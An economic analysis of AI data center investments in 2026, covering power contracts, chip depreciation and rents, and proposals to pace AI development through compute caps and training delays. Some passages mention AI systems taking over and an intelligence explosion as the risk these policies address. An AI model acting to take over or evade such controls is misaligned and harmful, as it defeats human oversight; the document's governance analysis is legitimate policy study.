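Nuclear restarts come with longer contracts. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, is restarting. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which NextEra plans to restart. Other customers would buy this electricity, but perhaps not at a price that covers the plants' costs. A reactor needs much the same staff and security however much it generates, and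 the one at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. If Microsoft stopped paying and market prices returned to their earlier level, Constellation could again have to decide whether to close it.

Grid equipment is useful to other customers if it connects places they also need connected. The Louisiana settlement roughly follows that distinction. Meta pays for the substations and short lines that serve its own site, which would have little value without a large customer there. Entergy can charge all its customers for a 60-mile line that strengthens the wider grid. The Lens puts the cost of that line at $550 million, which ratepayers will share even if Meta stays.

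These assets keep much of their value if one data center closes while demand elsewhere is growing. They would lose more value if AI demand fell across the country, because many utilities would have spare plants at the same time and the prices of turbines and wholesale power would drop. Ratepayers would face the largest bills when the plants were hardest to sell.

### How minimum payments affect the data center's owner

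Minimum payments protect households by making the data center's owner pay for capacity it no longer needs. They also reduce what the owner would save by closing the site. In the earlier example, with a minimum payment of 1 a year, the site closes when revenue falls to 3 instead of 4.

An exit fee like Ohio's makes it easier for an owner to close a site before its contract ends. Suppose eight years of the contract remain. An owner that closes the site then owes 3 under the exit option instead of 8 in minimum payments, which is less than 0.4 a year over the eight years. Ignoring interest, the owner now closes when revenue falls below about 3.6. The utility then has to find another customer for the last five years or charge its ratepayers.

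For a large AI campus, however, the power plants are a small part of the investment. They cost $1.4–2.5 million per megawatt in Louisiana, while Lee and Greenbaum estimate that the data center costs $15–20 million per megawatt before the chips. An owner that has spent that much on buildings, and more on chips, already has a strong reason to keep the site running, and minimum payments for power add only a little to it. A balance of several billion dollars matters much more to ratepayers, who have no share in the profits from AI.

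Even with weaker protection for households, there would be pressure to keep a data center open. If Meta could leave Louisiana without paying, the state's regulators and households would stand to lose billions of dollars, so they would have a reason to oppose any policy that might drive it out. Strong minimum payments put that risk on the company that chose to build. They also make developers consider the cost before they sign, when a slowdown is cheapest. Regulators can therefore protect households without adding much to the momentum behind AI, if the payments last as long as the plants.

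## Whether the assets are tied to one way of building AI

A power plant can sell its electricity to a factory if an AI company no longer wants it, whereas an AI chip is good for little besides AI. In economists' terms, chips have far higher asset specificity than power plants, meaning they lose much more of their value when moved to their next best use.

A chip may be nearly worthless outside AI, but if developers change how they train AI, its next best use is probably another kind of AI. It might therefore lose no value, as long as the new method can run on it.

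### What each layer costs and how long it lasts

Lee and Greenbaum's prices can be used to break down the cost of a new AI data center. They assume that each of Nvidia's Rubin chips uses 3 kilowatts, so a megawatt of computing equipment is about 333 chips. At $80,500 each, including the servers around them, the chips cost $26.8 million. The building costs another $15 million. Cooling and other overheads raise the site's power needs to 1.2 megawatts, which costs $3 million to supply.

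| Layer | Working life | Share of cost | Next best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Four to six years | About 60%, including servers | Serving models, or rental to another AI company |
| Networking | Five to six years | Part of the chips' share | Linking smaller groups of chips |
| Cooling | As long as the building, unless new chips run hotter | Part of the building's share | Chips that run no hotter than the present ones |
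| Buildings | About 20 years | About 33% | Newer AI chips, or ordinary cloud computing |
| Grid connection | Several decades | Part of the share for power | Any large electricity user on the same site |
| Power plants | 25 years or more | About 7% | Other customers on the grid |

Chips account for an even larger share of the yearly cost. Spread over five years, they cost $5.4 million a year, while the building and power supply, spread over 20 and 25 years, together cost less than $0.9 million a year. After five years the owner has written off the chips, and about 30% of the original investment remains on the books, all of it in assets that would suit almost any way of training AI in a large data center.

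Networking is more closely tied to current methods. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Answering one user's question takes far fewer chips. If training no longer needed such large groups, part of what owners paid for the links would be wasted. Judging by rents, customers still seem to value them. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in late November that prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk had an interest in saying so, since reports of SpaceX's price cuts had just unsettled investors.

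A cluster can also suit one company badly and another well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites. SpaceX instead rented the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Buildings lose more value if they are no longer used for AI at all. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that a traditional cloud data center costs roughly $10 million per megawatt, half to two-thirds as much as a next-generation AI site, which needs stronger cooling and power equipment. Ordinary cloud customers don't need the extra equipment and wouldn't pay for it, so a third to a half of the building's cost could be lost. That fraction is a rough estimate, because some of the difference may reflect general increases in construction prices.

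Continued scaling can strand data centers even if the training method stays the same, and the next generation of the same kind of chip may be a greater risk to them than a new method would be. Lee and Greenbaum write that data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the newest chips need. Refitting older sites is difficult too. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Facilities Dive in early 2025 that installing liquid cooling was "a much heavier lift for retrofits".

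### The dispute over how long chips last

To work out the depreciation on a chip, a company subtracts whatever it expects to get for the chip at the end from the price, and spreads the rest over the years it expects to use it. Most companies charge the same amount each year:

yearly depreciation = (price − resale value) / years of use.

A $60,000 chip with no resale value depreciates by $10,000 a year over six years, or $20,000 a year over three. If the owner can sell the chip for $24,000 after three years, it depreciates by only $12,000 a year, so a good resale market removes most of the difference.

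The company pays $60,000 for the chip either way, and assuming a longer life only moves the expense into later years. But if chips really become useless after three years, the owner has to buy them twice as often. In the earlier example, chips made up 6 of the yearly capital charge of 8. Halving their life doubles the chip charge to 12, ignoring interest. The owner then needs revenue above 16 instead of 10 to replace the chips, and above 18 instead of 12 to build a new site. The owner still switches off existing chips only when revenue falls below 4. Shorter chip lives therefore make continued scaling more expensive but give owners no reason to shut down the chips they already have.

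Large technology companies once assumed that their servers would last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, and it recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it was retiring early. Also in early 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which reduced its expenses for that year. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the lifespans it assumes for its data centers, according to *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

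Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks these lives are much too long. In late 2025 he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The case for his view is that Nvidia now releases a much better chip every year, so owners will want to replace the old ones long before six years have passed.

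Cooper is not persuaded. An asset's useful life in the accounts is the time a particular company plans to use it, so Amazon and Meta can both be right. A company that assumes too long a life will also have to correct it later. Suppose it depreciates the $60,000 chip over six years and, after two, concludes that the chip has only one year left. It has charged $20,000 so far and must charge the other $40,000 in the third year, four times the charge in each earlier year. Executives would have to explain that to shareholders, which gives them some reason to be realistic, although those who chose the estimate may have left by then.

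A chip that still works after six years would not settle the argument either. The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip's earnings inside a business can differ greatly from its resale price. Meta uses chips to rank advertisements and doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, so a chip could be valuable to Meta but hard to sell. Meta would have good reason to keep it running, but a lender holding it as collateral could still lose money.

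### What older chips earned in late 2026

Rental prices have mostly gone against Burry so far. Nvidia began shipping its H100 chip in 2022. By November 2026 the chip rented for about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). If an H100 and its share of the server cost $40,000 and the chip runs constantly for six years, depreciation is 76 cents an hour, which leaves more than $2 an hour of the rent for electricity, space, staff and profit.

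Older chips are still in demand. CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The article attributes their continued profitability partly to power constraints and older infrastructure.

In mid-October, one index based on actual transactions put the H100's rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Either price would comfortably cover six-year depreciation.

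But these rents may owe more to a shortage than to the chips' durability. The H100's rent rose 22% in a month to early September, which *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributed to companies being unable to get enough newer chips. The financial website ZeroHedge has suggested another cause, that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, so companies rented chips they would otherwise have bought. Despite the increase, November's rent was still below its level in September 2024, when that index began.

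By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Parekh adds that SpaceX was offering those H200s for about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI startups that had apparently rented more than they could use. In June JPMorgan expected supply to grow much further, with shipments of AI chips rising from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

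Rents would have to fall a long way before owners switched off working chips. If an H100 and its share of the cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 15 cents an hour. Even if the rent fell by nine-tenths, to 31 cents, the owner would do better to leave the chip on, unless staff and repairs cost more than the remaining 16 cents or the owner needed the space for a newer chip. Many companies that had borrowed to buy chips would be bankrupt before rents fell that far.

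On this evidence, six years is a reasonable life for chips bought up to about 2022. Nobody yet knows whether that will hold for chips bought in 2026, at higher prices and in much larger numbers.

### From larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning

Developers have already made one large change in method without changing their hardware. Until 2024, they improved language models mainly by making each new model larger than the last and pretraining it on more text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text.

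In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had also trained heavily with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and programming problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar method, and the other leading developers soon had reasoning models too.

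Reasoning models run on the same kind of chips as their predecessors. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which is the same calculation as serving users, so companies could use chips they had already bought for pretraining or serving. Reasoning models also produce far more text for each answer because they reason at length, which increased demand for chips in both reinforcement learning and serving.

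It also became harder to tell capabilities R&D from serving by looking at the hardware. Companies can move chips between the two, so chips that served customers during a pause could return to training afterwards.

This was a fairly easy test, though, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust the numbers in a large neural network, and both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do best. A method that suited the chips badly might never have been developed far enough to be considered, because of the hardware lottery.

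### The research bets of Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun

Two of the field's best-known researchers have left large companies to look for approaches that differ more from current ones. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years, did as much as anyone to establish the scaling paradigm. In November 2025 he said that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research. He thought current models generalize much worse than people, and that making them a hundred times larger would not transform them.

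Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by then. He acknowledged that rivals had more compute but said they used much of it to serve customers, so the gap in compute for research was smaller than it looked. He also argued that proving a new idea does not require the largest computers.

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He considers language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, and wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. His approach hides part of a scene and trains the model to predict a simplified description of the missing part. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how leaves move in the wind.

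The money these companies have raised roughly limits the compute they can seek. At Lee and Greenbaum's price of $80,500 per chip, $3 billion would buy about 37,000 Rubin chips and $1 billion about 12,000, with nothing left for salaries or electricity. Anthropic has just given up more chips than that in a single lease, although those chips are older and slower.

Neither bet depends on unusual hardware. Safe Superintelligence arranged in 2025 to use Google's AI chips. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a model of the kind LeCun favors. It is a neural network that learned from more than a million hours of video and runs on ordinary AI chips. If either researcher is right, most of the installed equipment would still be usable. It is less clear whether the world would need as much of it. Sutskever and LeCun are looking for methods that learn more from less experience, but a company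 that found one might well want to run it on every chip it could get.

### DeepSeek and the fear of needing less compute

Investors have already had one scare about a method that needs far less compute. In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, a language model, and said its final training run cost $5.6 million. The figure left out salaries and earlier experiments, but American companies were spending far more. DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3, less than a month later.

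On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that if a few thousand chips were enough to train a leading model, Nvidia's customers would stop ordering hundreds of thousands.

Those who disagreed pointed to the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same can happen with AI if demand responds strongly enough to price.

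Suppose a new method cuts the compute for each task to a tenth, and prices fall in proportion. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* stays constant, customers run 10^*e* times as many tasks, and the total compute they use changes by a factor of

10^(*e* − 1).

Total compute doubles if the elasticity is 1.3, falls by half if it is 0.7, and stays the same if it is exactly 1, because the extra use then offsets the saving.

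K.R. Sridhar, the head of Bloom Energy, told Facilities Dive that sending a gigabyte of data took about a tenth as much energy in 2024 as in 2010, but that growth in traffic had more than offset the saving. His company sells power equipment to data centers, so he would be expected to say this. Parekh notes that from late August to late November 2026, Anthropic's prices for using its models fell 49%, while the rent on Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48%. That fits an elasticity above 1, but a shortage of new chips could also have raised rents.

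Spending did not fall. Shortly after the crash, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning to invest a combined $325 billion in 2025, 46% more than in 2024. They plan to invest more than twice that in 2026. Fitzgerald finds that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, they spent 84% as much as in all of 2024.

This record shows that companies expected to find uses for more compute. It does not prove that DeepSeek's savings caused any of the increase, since rivalry and the move to reasoning models were raising demand at the same time. Lee and Greenbaum conclude that the episode was not a fundamental shift, but that companies could still change how much they invest if an innovation greatly reduced the compute needed for both training and serving models.

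Such an innovation would cause the most trouble if demand took years to catch up. After R1's release, venture capitalist Gabriel Kra told Facilities Dive that cutting the growth in AI's electricity use to a fifth or a tenth would have "big implications" for power companies that rely on expensive contracts with hyperscalers. Nadkarni recalled that the market took years to absorb the surplus of fiber-optic cable and data centers left by the dot-com boom.

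AI use could also move away from data centers. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that people may come to run smaller models on their own phones and computers. Data center chips would then sit unused however popular AI became. But cheap models can also keep older chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, expects demand for open-weight models to extend the useful lives of older chips.

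No owner has much reason to resist a more efficient method, even one that might eventually lower rents. A company that ignored a tenfold saving would get a tenth as much from each chip as competitors that had adopted it. Each owner would therefore switch, even though all of them might be worse off once everyone had done so.

### Methods that need different hardware

Resistance is more likely if a new method cannot run on existing chips. Unconventional AI, a company founded by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to develop a different kind of chip. Today's chips represent every number as a string of ones and zeros, and use much of their energy moving those numbers between memory and processor. Rao wants to build circuits that calculate through their physical behavior, such as the way their voltages change over time. He hopes to approach the efficiency of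 the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

If this works, it would strand the chips and much of the networking. Suppose the new hardware arrives in large quantities three years after a company opens a data center. If the company depreciates its chips over five years, it would still have two-fifths of their cost on its books, which is $10.7 million of the $44.8 million originally spent per megawatt. The building and power supply would keep most of their value if owners filled them with the new machines, but could lose much of it if those machines used so little electricity that nobody needed a site that large.

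A company that owns working chips would often wait before switching to better hardware. Suppose a data center brings in $12 million a year with either kind of hardware. The old chips cost $4 million a year to run and $6 million a year to buy, while the new hardware costs $1 million to run and the same $6 million to buy. A company with an empty building would choose the new hardware, which leaves it $5 million a year instead of $2 million. But a company that has already paid for the old chips has $8 million a year left if it keeps them and $5 million if it switches, so it waits until they wear out and then buys the new hardware. Sunk spending on chips can therefore delay better hardware by about one chip lifetime, which is five or six years.

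Nvidia could prolong the delay by cutting its prices. According to Lee and Greenbaum, Nvidia keeps about 75% of what it charges for data center chips as gross profit, so a $60,000 chip costs about $15,000 to produce. A newcomer has to beat the price Nvidia could charge if it had to, which is much lower than its current price. A price cut would also reduce the resale value of the chips Nvidia's customers already own.

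Custom chips are making the installed equipment less flexible. Several large companies now design their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Lee and Greenbaum explain that these chips do specific tasks more cheaply but are less flexible. An owner that saves money this way has more to lose if models change in a way the designers didn't foresee.

### How long resistance to new hardware could last

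Existing data centers can run new algorithms that work on their current chips, and their owners will adopt more efficient ones even though doing so might reduce rents. The owners have reason to resist new hardware, but in an industry growing this fast, that resistance should weaken quickly overall. If TrendForce's forecast is right, the nine largest cloud companies will spend more in 2027 than in 2025 and 2026 combined. The chips installed today will therefore be a small part of the total within a few years, and any company opening a new site can choose the new hardware immediately.

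Signed orders could keep the industry on current hardware for longer. The last of the Google chips that Anthropic has arranged to use are due in 2031 and could run until 2036 or 2037. If better hardware appeared in 2029, its makers would have to sell to customers who had already committed much of their money to other suppliers.

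## Whether slowing AI development would leave the data centers idle

A lab owes its suppliers for compute whether it uses the chips to develop a better model or to serve an existing one. If customers would buy the compute that labs now use for research, a slowdown would leave few chips idle, and the labs could keep paying their cloud providers and landlords. Otherwise, the contracts give the labs a strong reason to oppose a slowdown. Much also depends on exactly what a government or company stops.

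### Four kinds of slowdown

A halt to new construction leaves every finished data center running and probably makes it more valuable. Chip makers and builders lose orders, and the owners of half-built sites lose what they have spent on them.

A cap on compute for capabilities R&D limits the share of a company's compute that can go toward making more capable models. The company keeps all of its chips but has to find other uses for some of them.

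Delaying a training run frees its chips for a few weeks. The company can use them for experiments or for serving models to users, so they don't have to sit idle. If they did, the loss would be moderate. At the prices given earlier for chips, buildings and power supply, a one-gigawatt data center depreciates by about $6.2 billion a year, so six idle weeks would cost about $700 million.

Only a shutdown of large clusters leaves data centers idle by design, and the owner then loses all the revenue and saves only the avoidable costs. If the shutdown only banned using the chips as one large machine, it would cost the owner much less, because the owner could split the cluster into small groups for serving models and would waste only part of the networking.

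### Larsen and Dean's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, November 2026), the most concrete plan for a cap, proposes that AI companies first prove how they use their compute and then move most of it out of capabilities R&D.

A company would begin by logging every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would then sort the jobs, counting any work that makes models more capable as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes them safer. Because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, the company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It would also estimate how much compute was idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or racks not yet in use.

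Next, the company would publish the shares. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest publishing them every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Once outsiders could trust the figures, the company would shift compute to serving and safety work. Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with a made-up company.

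| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Audits matter even for rules that never mention compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen also expect companies to try renting outside compute or labeling capabilities research as something else. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported.

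Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by roughly a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress very fast. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

Such an estimate has to assume when the explosion would otherwise happen, how far research progress depends on compute, and how many companies obey the cap. A much cruder calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a company's total compute multiplies by *g* each year. Cutting the R&D share from 64% to 15% then sets its R&D compute back by

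log(64/15) / log(*g*) years.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the setback from a cap is a little over a year. If compute only doubled each year, the setback would be slightly more than two years, so a cap causes a longer delay when companies are building slowly. The formula leaves out better algorithms, which could shorten the delay by letting researchers do more with the same compute.

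### How much more the labs would have to sell

To keep the chips busy, a lab has to increase paid use in proportion to the compute it assigns to serving. In Larsen and Dean's example, serving rises from 19% to 51% of compute, so paid use has to rise to 2.7 times its original level.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more demanding plan. The government could begin with a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could then let training resume but require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.

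The last column of the table shows how far prices could fall before the lab earned less than it did at the start, assuming it sold all the extra capacity.

| Policy | Serving share | Required growth in paid use | Price cut that leaves revenue unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's example | 19% to 51% | 2.7 times | 63% |
| 15% cap, with all the freed compute used for serving | 19% to 68% | 3.6 times | 72% |
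| 70% minimum for serving | 19% to 70% | 3.7 times | 73% |
| Pause, with all compute used for serving | 19% to 100% | 5.3 times | 81% |
| 15% cap at a lab that already uses 45% for serving | 45% to 70% | 1.6 times | 36% |

Anthropic's accounts offer a rough test of whether a company could still pay for its compute if it paused research. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue covered the whole compute bill, including research, 1.8 times over. If all the research chips had stood idle for those six months, neither figure would have changed much, although Anthropic would have had no new models to sell afterwards.

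If Anthropic had divided its spending as in Larsen and Dean's example, serving would have cost $1.7 billion and capabilities R&D $5.7 billion. Serving may have taken a larger share. In an August podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt it used for serving, while a megawatt of compute cost $10–15 million. Serving would then cost at least 20–30 cents of every dollar of revenue. For Anthropic, that comes to $3.3–4.9 billion, or 36–55% of its compute and infrastructure spending. The table's last row assumes a share in the middle of that range. A lab with that share would have to sell only 1.6 times as much.

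On either assumption, Anthropic could have paid for a pause in the first half of 2026. Its later bills are much larger, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. It could cover them if it sold 2.7 times as much as in the third quarter of 2026 and prices fell by no more than 36%. The contracts will also deliver more chips, which would give it more to sell but make it harder to keep prices up.

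### Whether customers would buy it

In the spring of 2026, demand for AI exceeded what the labs could supply. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened peak-hour limits on paid use and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold.

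If those rates continued and demand matched capacity at the start, demand would catch up with a 2.7-fold increase in serving capacity after about 11 months. Capacity may be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold. At that rate, demand would take about 15 months to catch up. In the meantime, labs would have to cut their prices or leave some chips idle.

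The size of the price cut depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose demand does not grow, and a lab has to sell 2.7 times as much through lower prices alone. With an elasticity of 1.3, it has to cut prices by 53%, and its revenue rises by about a quarter. With an elasticity of 0.7, it has to cut them by 76% and loses about a third of its revenue. A megawatt that earned $50 million would still bring in about $12 million after the larger cut, which is roughly what the compute costs.

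Other users could take some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five had moved 32% of their compute to serving, as in Larsen and Dean's example, they would have freed less than 16% of the world's total. That total tripled in 2025, so builders were adding that much compute in under two months. Patel says about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, so the five labs' share has probably grown since.

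There are good reasons to doubt that demand would keep growing tenfold. For a model of a given size, Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and capacity at 500 million to 20 billion, ranges too wide to establish that there was a shortage. By late November the shortage of chips seemed to be easing. Better models have also created some of the demand. A company that would not let today's model handle its accounts might trust next year's, and a slowdown would postpone that sale.

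In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) are more optimistic about selling what already exists, arguing that slower construction will let developers refocus on useful applications. But they also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If Gartner is right, companies will have trouble paying for their data centers even without a slowdown, and filling them with customers at low prices will not cover the cost.

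### What happens when only one lab slows down

A lab that slows down alone has to sell its extra capacity while its rivals' models improve. Anthropic's prices roughly halved in the three months to late November 2026, even though it was still improving its models. If a lab stopped improving its models, immediately sold 2.7 times as much at the old price, and then had to halve its price every three months to keep those customers, its revenue after three months would be about a third higher than before the pause. After six months it would be about a third lower. Revenue would fall less if each chip produced more tokens, since the chip could then earn the same at a lower price per token. Customers might also leave despite the price cuts, which would reduce revenue further.

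The lab could instead rent its spare chips to a competitor. The rent would cover its costs, but the competitor might use the chips for its own research, in which case development across the industry would slow very little. If a cap applied to every lab, no lab would lose customers to a rival that had kept its research going, and rivals could not legally take over its unused research compute.

### What the AI companies have done

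In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Lifland and colleagues report that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comment describing the signers as people who wanted better chatbots, doctors and science but did not want superintelligence in 2027. Shifting compute from R&D to serving would suit people with those preferences.

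By then, according to Altman, a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had already forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI could evidently interrupt training despite its contracts, at least for a while.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. In its October prospectus, it promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine its safety practices with roughly the access of an employee. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as treating most other forms of pacing as a matter for the whole industry.

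On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

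EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the pretraining delay leaves the rest of Anthropic's research running. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use the compute for the later stages of their training. If so, the delay is part of a normal cycle. Either way, the announcement gives no reason to think any chips will stand idle.

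Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic could still lose customers over the six weeks.

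Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to slow AI progress more than the pretraining delay. If the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

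A waiting period before deployment barely affects the data centers, since researchers can keep the chips busy with an older model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

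### Whether contracts or rivalry explain Anthropic's policy

The timing of Anthropic's decisions suggests that rivalry mattered more than infrastructure. Two months before it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic had signed only about an eighth of the infrastructure commitments it had in November 2026, though it may already have been negotiating some of the rest.

Anthropic's stated reasons also point to rivalry. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's prospectus says it will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. A prospectus naturally stresses competition because companies have to warn investors about it. But Amodei gave a related reason in an essay for the general public, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build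 it first, because its benefits are great, and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

Anthropic says the race prevents it from stopping, but it also contributes to that race. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit.

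None of this rules out pressure from investors and suppliers. Amodei has complained in an interview that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against even modest restrictions. Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments outstanding when it announced the November delay, but that delay was too short to test whether the commitments would prevent a longer one. A pause of a year or more would meet the much larger bills due from late 2027. Until then, an agreement binding its rivals would probably do more to help Anthropic slow down than easier terms from its suppliers.

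### A moratorium on new data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide, and some local governments have adopted their own moratoria.

Critics argue that a moratorium on new data centers targets the wrong thing if the aim is to slow AI, because companies could still use all their existing compute for capabilities R&D. They could also build in other countries and, unless the law forbade it, keep replacing old chips with better ones in the same buildings. The companies with the most compute would face less competition from newcomers, who depend more on new data centers.

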